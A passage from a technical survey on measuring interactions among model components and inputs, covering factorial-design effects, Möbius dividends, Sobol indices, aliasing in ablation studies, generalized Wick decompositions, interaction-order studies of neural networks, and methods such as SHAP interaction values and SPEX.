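Nitrogen alone adds 47.8 to the yield and potash alone subtracts 9.8. With both, the yield is 28.2 lower than it would be if the two effects added. If we treat the fertilizers as players, these three numbers are their dividends, which Yates calculated 24 years before Harsanyi's paper on bargaining.

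Yates preferred averages, so his *main effect* of nitrogen is the mean of its effects with and without potash, (47.8 + 19.6)/2 = 33.7. The main effect of potash is −23.9. The *interaction* is half the second difference, or −14.1. The factor of one half gives all three numbers the same precision and lets an experimenter recover any simple comparison by adding or subtracting these numbers. For example, the effect of nitrogen without potash is 33.7 − (−14.1) = 47.8.

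For ablations, let $x_i$ be +1 when component i is intact and −1 when it is ablated. The Walsh–Fourier sum then becomes

$$v = \sum_{S} \beta_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

where each coefficient $\beta_S$ is the average, over all coalitions, of the score times the product of the signs in S. The main effect of i is $2\beta_i$, and the average second difference of i and j is $4\beta_{ij}$, which is their Banzhaf interaction index. For the three-head model, this gives

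$$v = \tfrac18\left(3 + x_A + x_B + 3x_C - x_Ax_B + x_Ax_C + x_Bx_C - x_Ax_Bx_C\right)$$

### Changing the coding

The dividends are the coefficients of the same function when each component is coded as 0 or 1. They measure effects relative to the empty cell, where every studied component is off, while the ±1 coefficients measure effects relative to the average of all the cells. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) describes an "anchored" decomposition, which applies Möbius inversion to effects measured relative to one chosen point. That point can also be the intact model, with each variable equal to 1 when its component is ablated.

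| Term | From the empty cell | From the average | From the intact cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 3/8 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3/8 | −1 |
| A, B | 0 | −1/8 | −1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A, B, C | −1 | −1/8 | 1 |

To get from the first column to the second, substitute $a = (1 + x_A)/2$ and its equivalents into ac + bc − abc. The product ac becomes

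$$\tfrac14\left(1 + x_A + x_C + x_Ax_C\right)$$

so a pair's dividend contributes to the constant and to both single terms as well as to the pair term. In general, $\beta_S$ is the sum of $m(T)/2^{|T|}$ over all sets T that contain S. Zhou and Gilmour (2024), in *$Q_B$-Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization*, derive the conversion in the other direction. For two components it is

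$$m(\emptyset) = \beta_\emptyset - \beta_A - \beta_B + \beta_{AB}, \qquad m(A) = 2\beta_A - 2\beta_{AB}, \qquad m(AB) = 4\beta_{AB}$$

Changing the coding only rescales the highest-order coefficient, but it rescales each lower-order coefficient and also adds parts of the higher-order ones to it. A claim like "head A has no effect of its own" can therefore be true in one coding and false in another.

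A least-squares fit that keeps every term up to some order predicts the same scores in 0/1 and ±1 coding, because each coding's terms up to that order are linear combinations of the other's. Methods that search for a few large coefficients do not have this guarantee, because the same function can need few terms in one coding and many in the other. An AND of k components needs one term in 0/1 coding and 2^k in ±1 coding. A k-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of components are on, needs 2^k − 1 terms in 0/1 coding but only a constant and one product in ±1 coding.

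*Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments* (2008) recommends measuring effects from a baseline if every factor has a natural null state, and from the average if some factor, such as gender, has none. Either "off" or "intact" could be a component's null state, since a component contributes nothing when off, but the model normally runs with it intact. In the toy model, effects measured from the empty cell show that A and B each need C, while those measured from the intact cell show that A and B can replace each other.

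### The Hoeffding decomposition and Sobol shares

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends main effects and interactions to inputs with any number of values. It writes a function of random inputs as a sum of terms, one for each subset of inputs:

$$f(X) = \sum_{S} f_S(X_S), \qquad f_S(X_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_T\right]$$

Wassily Hoeffding published this decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), the second formula is a Möbius transform of conditional expectations, so the terms are dividends too, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes. In this game, a set's value is the expected output when we know only the inputs in that set. If the inputs are on-off components, those outside the set are on or off at random instead of all off.

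Averaging any non-constant term over any one of its inputs, with the others fixed, gives 0. This makes different terms *orthogonal*, meaning that their product averages to 0. If S and T differ, one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging the product over that input first gives 0. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of f.

Suppose we sample the toy model's eight coalitions uniformly. The average score is 3/8. With A intact it is 1/2 and with A ablated it is 1/4, so A's term is $x_A/8$. The other terms likewise match the ±1 expression. Since $x^2 = 1$, each term's variance is its squared coefficient:

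| Terms | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 1/64 + 1/64 + 9/64 = 11/64 | 11/15 |
| Pairs | 3 × 1/64 = 3/64 | 3/15 |
| Triple | 1/64 | 1/15 |
| All terms | 15/64 | 1 |

These shares are called *Sobol indices*. They sum to 1, so *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes each one as a percentage of the output's variance. Ma and colleagues use this decomposition to measure how much variance single SAE features leave unexplained.

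Variance shares lose the sign of an interaction because they square its coefficient. The substitutes A and B have a coefficient of −1/8, while A and C, which work together, have +1/8, and both pairs get a share of 1/15. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) shows that this holds for any function of on-off variables, because the Sobol index of a set is proportional to the square of its Banzhaf interaction index. A variance share can show how much a pair's average interaction matters, but not whether it is synergy or redundancy. A share of 0 doesn't rule out interaction either. In three-player majority voting, where each pair's interactions cancel on average, the single players explain 3/4 of the variance, the triple 1/4 and the pairs nothing.

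Summaries for single components also lose the sign. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) describes the *total-order* index, which adds up the variance shares of all sets that contain a component. In the toy model, the index is 12/15 for C and 4/15 each for A and B. These values sum to more than 1 because each interaction is counted once for every member. *Shapley effects* divide each interaction's variance equally among its members, which gives 31/45 for C and 7/45 each for A and B. Neither measure can be negative, so GPT-2 small's negative name movers would get positive scores for lowering the logit difference.

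The shares also depend on how the experimenter samples coalitions. If each head stays intact with probability 0.9, C's own term explains 91% of the variance. The pair AB explains 6.8%, about the same as before, but the shares for AC and BC each fall from 6.7% to 0.08%.

### Fractional designs and aliasing

Factorial experiments soon become too large to run in full, so statisticians often run a chosen fraction of the combinations. For three heads, one half-fraction consists of the four coalitions in which $x_Ax_Bx_C = +1$:

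| Intact | $x_A$ | $x_Bx_C$ | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The columns for A and for the interaction of B and C are identical, so no analysis of these four runs can separate the two effects, which statisticians call *aliases*. The estimated coefficient for A is $\beta_A + \beta_{BC} = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4$. The estimates for B and C are also 1/4, so the three heads appear equally important. The other half-fraction estimates the differences between the same pairs of coefficients, which are 0 for A and B and 1/2 for C, so only C appears to matter. The true coefficients are 1/8 for A and B and 3/8 for C.

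Ablating one head at a time is a fractional design as well, because it runs only the intact model and the coalitions with one head missing. The measured effect of ablating A is a mixture of A's main effect and every interaction that involves A:

$$v(ABC) - v(BC) = 2\left(\beta_A + \beta_{AB} + \beta_{AC} + \beta_{ABC}\right) = 2\left(\tfrac18 - \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 - \tfrac18\right) = 0$$

Aliasing can be less of a problem with more factors. A half-fraction for five components can alias each main effect with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction with a three-way one, so the estimates are accurate if high-order interactions are small. Ferrere and colleagues found that single and pair terms often captured most of the variance in models of tabular data. But the assumption that high-order interactions are small fails badly when components all depend on each other. If the score is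 1 when all five components are present and 0 otherwise, every coefficient with ±1 coding is 1/32, whatever its order. One half-fraction then estimates each main-effect coefficient as 1/16, and the other as 0.

Ablation experiments usually choose coalitions at random instead. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) points out that independent ±1 choices make the design-matrix columns for single components and pairs orthogonal on average. A finite sample only approximates this, and fixing the number of ablated components can make columns highly correlated. If two components are always on or off together, no amount of data can separate their single effects from their interaction.

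Erramilli tested random designs on an artificial system with 64 components, in which only four of the 2,080 single and pair effects were non-zero. A sparse regression recovered them using 64 to 72 measurements, while testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016. In another test, an irrelevant component was switched on and off together with a relevant one in every training run. Checking predictions on new runs with independent patterns helped suppress the false effect. This check is sensible for ablation studies generally, although Erramilli did not try the harder case in which a false pair mimics a true one.

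### When the inputs are dependent

An experimenter can switch components on and off independently of one another, but the outputs of heads that process the same prompt tend to be correlated. Hoeffding's formula therefore no longer isolates interactions if the inputs to the decomposition are activation values instead of on-off switches.

This is why the additive function x₁ + x₂ gained a spurious interaction when its inputs were correlated. If both inputs are normal with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the total variance is 3, and each input alone appears to explain 2.25 of it, or 75%. The two shares sum to 150%, which leaves −50% for the interaction.

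The *generalized functional ANOVA*, which Charles Stone and Giles Hooker developed, requires only that each term be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its inputs, so the terms for x₁ and x₂ may be correlated. For x₁ + x₂ it correctly returns x₁, x₂ and no interaction. The variances of these terms sum to 2, while the variance of x₁ + x₂ is 3. The remaining 1 comes from their covariance, which belongs to neither input alone. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique, and give explicit building blocks for its terms, when the inputs lie in a bounded box and their joint density has an upper bound and a positive lower bound. Perfectly redundant inputs break this condition because some combinations of their values never occur.

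Shapley effects remain non-negative and sum to 1 when inputs are dependent. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they do not distinguish interaction from dependence. For example, each input has a Shapley effect of 1/2 both in x₁ + x₂ with correlated inputs and in x₁x₂ with independent inputs of mean 0.

### Generalized Wick and cumulant products

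This problem arises in resample ablation. An experimenter who replaces the outputs of two heads can take both replacements from the same prompt, which preserves the correlation between them, or from separate prompts, which destroys it. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) develops an ANOVA-like decomposition for interpretability that uses both kinds of replacement.

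Let f(x₀, y₀) be the score on one prompt, where x₀ and y₀ are the outputs of two heads. The *generalized Wick product* is the part of the score that remains after subtracting the average score and the separate contributions of x₀ and y₀:

$$\omega = f(x_0,y_0) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x_0,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(X,y_0) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{X|Y} f - \mathbb{E}_{XY} f$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{XY}$ is the average when both values come from the same prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_{X|Y}$ is the average when they come from separate prompts. For independent inputs, the two averages are equal and ω is the pair term of Hoeffding's decomposition.

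The paper's companion post works through the product f = x·y. Suppose X and Y both have mean 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the current prompt has x₀ = 3 and y₀ = 2:

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | E[XY] | 1.5 |
| x₀ alone | (x₀ − E[X]) E[Y] | 2 |
| y₀ alone | E[X] (y₀ − E[Y]) | 1 |
| x₀ and y₀ together | (x₀ − E[X])(y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y) | 1.5 |
| Score | x₀y₀ | 6 |

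Resampling x alone on this prompt would lower the score by (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. This is twice the contribution of x₀ in the table because y₀ is twice its average. If y₀ were 0, resampling x would have no effect.

With separate draws, the pair term ω is the second difference on a prompt minus the average second difference over all prompts. On this prompt the second difference is (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2, and the average is the covariance, 0.5, so ω is 1.5. The generalized Wick product therefore measures how far a prompt's interaction departs from the average. This suits MacLeod and colleagues' proposal to look for unfamiliar interactions when a model processes new data, as a sign that the model may be working differently from before. It is less suitable for finding redundancy that is equally strong on every prompt, because ω would then be 0.

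The average interaction has its own measure, the *generalized cumulant product*, or generalized covariance:

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{XY} f - \mathbb{E}_{X|Y} f$$

For f = x·y, $K_f$ is the ordinary covariance. If X and Y are each either 0 or 1, $K_f$ equals the pair's dividend times their covariance. Two heads that always carry the same bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely, have a covariance of 1/4, so $K_f$ is −1/4 if the model computes OR and +1/4 if it computes AND. Both signs reverse if the heads always carry opposite bits. If the heads are independent, $K_f$ is 0 however strongly they interact. A negative value is therefore evidence of redundancy only if the experimenter knows how the heads' outputs are correlated.

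MacLeod and colleagues interpret the backup effect in the IOI circuit as a large generalized covariance between the inputs to the primary and backup name movers. This interpretation fits only approximately because Wang and colleagues resampled one group and knocked out the other.

For three heads, the interaction also depends on which two share a prompt:

$$K_f(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}_{XYZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{X|YZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{Y|XZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{Z|XY} f + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{X|Y|Z} f$$

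Fully decomposing the average score requires one average for each way of dividing the components into groups that share a prompt. There are 5 ways for three components, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. By comparison, the full factorial experiment on ten components has 1,024 coalitions.

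## Interaction order, representation bottlenecks and generalization

Averaging an interaction index over contexts hides how a pair's joint effect changes as more components are present. Several studies instead analyze interactions separately by context size or group size to find which ones trained networks learn and which carry over to new data. Nearly all treat parts of the input, such as image patches or words, as the players.

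Some of these papers use "order" to mean the number of players in the interacting group. In others, the group is always a pair, and "order" means the context size, which is the number of other players present.

### Context size and group size

The *multi-order interaction* of a pair is its average second difference over all contexts of one size. Papers write it as I^(m)(i,j), with m for the context size, but t avoids confusion with the dividend m(S):

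$$I^{(t)}(ij) = \binom{n-2}{t}^{-1} \sum_{|T|=t} \Delta_{ij}v(T), \qquad I(ij) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=0}^{n-2} I^{(t)}(ij)$$

The second formula holds because the Shapley interaction index weights all context sizes equally. In the toy model, the pair A and B has values of 0 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 1, which average to its index of −1/2.

A random context of size t contains a given set L of other players with a probability that depends only on the sizes, so

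$$I^{(t)}(ij) = \sum_{L \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\binom{t}{|L|}}{\binom{n-2}{|L|}}\; m(L \cup \{i,j\})$$

A pair's joint effect in a context of t other components includes dividends of orders 2 to t + 2, so larger contexts involve more orders. If a game has only single and pair dividends, the joint effect is the same at every context size.

The two kinds of order can differ greatly. An OR of many players has non-zero dividends of every order, but any two of its players interact only when all the others are absent. Conversely, a pair can interact strongly in the largest contexts even when all dividends above order three are zero. Suppose the pair has a dividend of 1 and the triples that contain it have equal dividends that sum to −2. When t of the other n − 2 players are present, the pair's joint effect is 1 − 2t/(n − 2), which is 1 with none of them present, 0 with half and −1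 with all.

### The representation bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, compared the strength of pair interactions at different context sizes. Their measure J^(t) takes the absolute value of I^(t) for each pair and input, averages over pairs and inputs, and divides the result by its mean over all context sizes.

Deng and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, all convolutional networks for image recognition, on three image datasets. They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and replaced masked patches with the average pixel value. They also tested two multilayer perceptrons on tabular data with 10 and 12 inputs. J was usually high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the inputs were present, and low at around 50%. They called this a *representation bottleneck*. In contrast, they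 argued, people learn little from the first few patches or the last few, and most from those in between.

A follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* by Deng, Ren and colleagues (December 2025), found the same U-shaped curve in vision transformers, models of 3D shapes and language models such as BERT. The curve appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and lasted until the end of training.

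Both papers explain the curve through training gradients. They write the network's output as a sum of single effects and pair effects at each context size, which is the second-order Shapley–Taylor decomposition with its contexts sorted by size. Each pair term averages over every context of size t. If the gradients of the second differences have mean 0, equal variance and no correlation across contexts, they largely cancel in this average. The typical gradient for the term is then proportional to

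$$F^{(t)} \propto \frac{n-1-t}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{t}}}$$

For 12 inputs, compared with the gradient in the empty context, the gradient is about 3% as large in mid-sized contexts and 9% as large in the full context.

The theoretical curve matched the measured ones only after Deng and colleagues replaced n with a much smaller number, which they justified by arguing that a network's features are redundant. With n = 256 patches, the formula would make interactions in mid-sized contexts about 10^−38 times as strong as those in the empty context. Contexts of 127 patches also overlap heavily, so their gradients are probably correlated and cancel much less than the formula implies.

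A more serious problem is that the measure can produce a U-shape by itself, because it averages over contexts before taking absolute values. If a network's scores were pure noise, independent across coalitions, every second difference would have the same variance, but I^(t) would average over one context at each end and over many in the middle. With 12 inputs, its typical size would be about 16 times smaller at t = 5 than at t = 0 or t = 10. Strong interactions whose signs vary with the context would also cancel. The curves therefore show that average joint effects are weak in middle-sized contexts, but not that networks fail to learn interactions there. A better test would take absolute values in each context first and compare the result with a noise baseline.

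The bottleneck may also depend on the training images. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) hypothesises that training on partly masked images strengthens interactions in middle-sized contexts. If so, some of the bottleneck comes from testing networks on masked images when they were not trained on them.

### Training for chosen context sizes

Deng and colleagues also designed training losses that strengthen or weaken interactions at chosen context sizes. The losses compare scores on two random coalitions, one inside the other, that contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of the inputs:

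$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(S_2) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\right]$$

When v(∅) = 0, the effects of single inputs cancel because a coalition twice as large contains twice as much of them on average. This leaves pair interactions in contexts of up to about r₂n inputs, with the most weight near r₁n. One loss trains the network to classify from this remainder alone. The other maximises the entropy of predictions made from the remainder, so that it carries little information about the class.

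Both losses shifted the J curves as intended, but accuracy changed little in the 2021 experiments. Across six combinations of network and dataset, networks that favoured small, middle-sized or large contexts all stayed within 2.7 percentage points of the accuracy reached with normal training. Raising the middle of the curve did not consistently improve accuracy, so the "bottleneck" did not clearly limit performance.

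The 2025 paper found larger differences in how closely networks fit their training data and how well they withstand adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors:

| Training | Training loss | Test loss minus training loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contexts suppressed | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.65% |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.33% |
| Small contexts suppressed | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.02% |

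The losses are for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the attack results are for an eight-layer perceptron on census data. Deng and colleagues conclude that interactions in small contexts generalize better, although test accuracies remained close. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they changed the training and measured the result.

However, the losses may also differ in how they affect the network's confidence. Suppressing large contexts uses the network's score on the complete input, so it may directly restrain overconfident predictions on normal images, whereas suppressing small contexts uses only coalitions with at most half the inputs. Some of the difference in test loss could therefore come from confidence.

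### Sparse dividends and the conditions for them

Work on group size uses dividends. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) that most dividends in trained networks are close to 0. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) extended the tests to more tasks and datasets. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, then proved an upper bound on the number of large dividends under three conditions:

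- No dividend above some order M is non-zero.
- The average score never falls as more inputs become visible.
- The average score does not collapse under masking. With ū(t) for the average score, relative to v(∅), when t inputs are visible, ū(t′) must be at least (t′/t)^p ū(t) for every t′ ≤ t, where p is a constant.

The argument connects the average scores with A_k, the sum of all dividends of order k. A random coalition of size t contains a given group of k inputs with probability "t choose k" divided by "n choose k", so

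$$\bar u(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_k$$

The average scores therefore determine every A_k, and the conditions limit how large each can be. Let η_k be the fraction of the total strength at order k that remains after positive and negative dividends cancel. The total strength is then |A_k|/η_k, so at most |A_k|/(η_k τ) dividends can exceed a threshold τ. If cancellation is nearly complete, η_k is tiny and the bound is weak.

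Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models, treating ten words in each sentence as players. Between 85% and 90% of sentences met the second condition, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 dividends exceeded 5% of the largest one, while the bound allowed 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the second condition also had few large dividends, 43 to 80 on average, so the theorem does not fully explain the sparsity.

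Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) present a version of the theory in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that uses two conditions, that the average score rises with the number of visible inputs and that it rises smoothly. They still rely on measurements for the amount of cancellation. The coefficient η averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. Their tests included language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of large AND and OR terms per input ranged from 10 to 79 across models, with no clear trend by model size. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives 50 to 150 as the usual number for language models.

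These counts depend partly on how the researchers extract the terms. They split every coalition's score into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the split that minimises the total size of all terms. With ten inputs, the search adjusts 1,024 numbers per example. It favours sparse answers, and Chen and colleagues found that different starting points can lead to very different terms.

Zhang, Ren and Lou also report that the 100 largest terms reproduce the outputs on all masked versions of an input, with an R² of 0.997. This fit shows that the description is accurate, but not that the network uses these terms.

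Ren, Gao and colleagues list cases in which dividends are not sparse, including random noise, parity tasks and ORs over many inputs. For example, an image network might compute an OR by recognising sky from any of several blue patches. Such an OR meets the second and third conditions, so only the assumption of no high-order dividends excludes it.

### Two phases of learning

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point*, the same group (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tracked interactions during the training of seven networks on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank and low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks gradually learned higher-order interactions. The gap between test and training loss began to widen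 shortly after the second phase started, which they interpret as the beginning of overfitting. Test accuracy was still rising at that point, so the networks were also learning something useful.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, derive the second phase from a model in which training gradually removes noise. Since noise of variance σ² in the scores gives a dividend of order k a noise variance of 2^k σ², they model a partly trained network as the set of weights w that minimises

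$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big(y_S - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_T 2^{|T|}\,w_T^2$$

where y_S is the fully trained network's score on coalition S. The penalty on a term doubles with each additional member. When σ² is large, only low-order terms are worth their penalty, and higher-order terms enter as σ² falls.

The predicted distributions over orders matched the measured ones well. However, the model's final interactions come from the trained network, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues chose σ² separately at each stage to give the best match. The doubling penalty also builds in the preference for low orders. The model is a plausible account of the second phase, but its fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

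Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, call the starting distribution *spindle-shaped* and show that it follows the number of groups of each size if the interactions are random. Ten inputs form 10 groups of one, 252 groups of five and one group of ten, so the total strength of random interactions peaks at the middle group sizes.

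Fine-tuning language models shows a similar sequence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Early in training, for instance within the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. New interactions of the same kind then appeared, and their growth correlated with a widening gap between training and test loss. The paper suggests using this change to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

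### Do low-order interactions generalize better?

Three kinds of comparison support the claim that low-order interactions generalize better than high-order ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the interactions that a network uses on training and test data, and found more overlap at low orders. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a second network of the same architecture on the test set, and found that it shared more than 70% of the first network's interaction strength at order one and 32.75% at order six. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues counted an interaction as generalizable if a different language model also had it with the same sign.

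All three measure agreement, which noise and chance also affect. High-order dividends are noisier, so they can differ even between two networks that compute nearly the same function. Chance agreement is more likely at low orders. With ten inputs there are ten possible AND terms of order one, so two networks that each have seven large ones must share at least four. At order five there are 252 possible terms, and two networks with seven large ones each could easily share none. A fair test would compare the agreement at each order with the agreement expected by chance and with the agreement between two networks trained on the same data from different random initializations.

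Deng and colleagues' training experiments avoid this problem, but they changed the context size of pairs instead of the size of the interacting group. Their results cannot simply be added to the evidence about high-order dividends, because a network with only pair and triple dividends can have strong interactions in large contexts, as the earlier example showed.

### Overfitting or an effect of masking?

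Cheng and colleagues describe high-order interactions with opposite signs as a typical symptom of overfitting. These interactions grow as the gap between test and training loss widens, which supports their view. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) adds that the interactions grow only on some training samples, which is consistent with a network memorising difficult examples.

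When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to trained networks' parameters, or adversarial changes to their inputs, the new interactions had the same spindle-shaped distribution as those from overfitting. They treat this as confirmation that the spindle marks interactions that do not generalize, but it also means that the shape cannot be used to identify the source of the noise.

Masking is one possible source. A photograph with grey patches or a sentence with blanked-out words may be unlike anything in training, so the network's score may vary erratically from one mask to the next. The Möbius transform would turn this variation into many high-order dividends with opposite signs, even if the network handles complete inputs well. Overfitting could also make responses to masked inputs more erratic, so the timing does not distinguish between the two explanations.

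Studies differ in their choice of baseline, the value that replaces a masked input. Cheng and colleagues use the average colour for images and a special mask token for language models, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues replace word embeddings with a vector meant to carry no information. The choice can affect the order of an interaction as well as its size. Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that swapping the masked and present states turns an OR into a kind of AND. An OR of five words has 31 non-zero dividends, of orders one to five, when measured from the fully masked sentence, but only a constant and one term of order five when measured from the complete sentence. The number of large terms and their distribution over orders therefore depend on the baseline as well as the network.

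Repeating the measurements with several realistic replacements for the masked values would help show whether the interactions come from overfitting or from masking. Interactions that come from overfitting should persist across replacements and be weaker in networks trained on more data. Interactions that change with the replacement are more likely to be effects of masking.

### Patches, words and attention heads

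All these experiments remove parts of the input and leave the network intact. Zhang, Ren and Lou stress that the interactions they study belong to the entire network rather than to particular neurons, and they contrast their work with research on circuits.

Interactions among inputs can be entirely different from interactions among heads. If one head detects the phrase "not good" by combining the two words, the words interact strongly, but no two heads need to interact. If instead two heads each copy the same name, and either copy is enough for the answer, the name is a single input with an effect of order one, while the two heads have a second difference of −1.

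The mathematics still applies when heads are the players. The multi-order interactions of two heads average to their Shapley interaction index, noise grows with group size, and averaging over many contexts can produce a U-shaped curve. But the findings about sparsity and learning phases are empirical, so they need separate tests on heads.

The conditions for sparsity may also fail for heads. If a behaviour requires 26 heads, the average score is 0 whenever fewer than 26 are intact, so no value of p satisfies the third condition. The dividends could still be as sparse as possible, with a single non-zero term of order 26. If instead any one of the 26 heads is enough, there are about 67 million non-zero dividends. The backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that this second structure could occur, and searching only for a few low-order AND terms would give a poor description of it.

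## From input features to heads: what changes when the players are components

Researchers developed interaction scores for input features before applying them to heads, and have reused some of the algorithms. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values for models built from decision trees. The players are the input features, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. A square table splits each pair's Shapley interaction index equally between two cells, and its diagonal holds what is left of each feature's Shapley value. These are the n-Shapley values of order 2 in a different layout. If the heads of the toy model were features, C would have 1/4 in each of its cells with A and B, and 1/6 on the diagonal. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values as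 the first measure of interactions within a single prediction, apart from listing a tree's decision paths.

Neural networks need other methods. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x and credits each input with the slope it accumulates on the way:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

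Integrated Gradients gives each input credit for the difference between the model's output f(x) and its output f(x′) at a baseline x′. Since this credit is itself a function of the input, Integrated Hessians applies the method again to find how much input j contributes to the credit of input i. The resulting scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). In the sentence "this movie was not bad", "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction in a transformer that correctly rates the review as positive. A simpler network that gets it wrong has mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad".

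However, the scores understate joint effects. For the product x·y, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, each input gets a credit of 1/2. The second step splits each 1/2 into 1/4 for the input itself and 1/4 for the pair, so half of a purely joint effect is credited to the inputs individually. Recursive Shapley, the index that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude with their baseline test, splits a pair's dividend in the same way.

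### Idioms and syntax

In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a masked one. In both models, tokens interacted more when they were close to each other and to the predicted token. At equal distances, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than average. Scores were highest for idioms such as "close call", whose words lose their usual meanings, and lower for phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep them. One would expect this if the models process idioms partly as units.

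The evidence about syntax is weaker. In GPT-2, tokens that were closer in the sentence's grammatical tree interacted more, but the correlations were only about −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, some correlations were negative and others positive. An earlier version of the work, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), had concluded the opposite, that BERT's interactions depend more on syntax than GPT-2's. The scores have no sign because each is the length of a vector of interactions, so a high score could mean that two tokens depend on each other or that either can replace the other.

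Tests on models with known rules give some idea of how far to trust such methods. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained models to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammars. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only in specific configurations.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Scoring every group soon becomes impossible as the groups get larger. A 1,000-word text has about 500,000 pairs of words and 8 × 10^12 groups of five. *SPEX* avoids listing them by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and choosing masks that reveal them.

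SPEX deliberately uses aliasing, the mixing of effects in fractional factorial designs. It runs the model on a structured fraction of all masks, which sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and gives only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them. To identify the group that a large value belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen set of inputs flipped from masked to present or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's members. Flipping one input at a time would reveal the members, but it would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 inputs. SPEX instead takes the flipped sets from an error-correcting code, which can identify any group of up to five inputs with about 50 repeats. It sorts the coefficients into bins in three random ways, so groups that share a bin in one sorting usually separate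 in another. The total is about 38,000 model runs.

On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs one at a time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, its strongest interactions tended to contain the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list sentences without showing how they combine, while SPEX produces interactions. The comparison therefore tests whether SPEX finds the right sentences, but not whether it describes their joint effect correctly.

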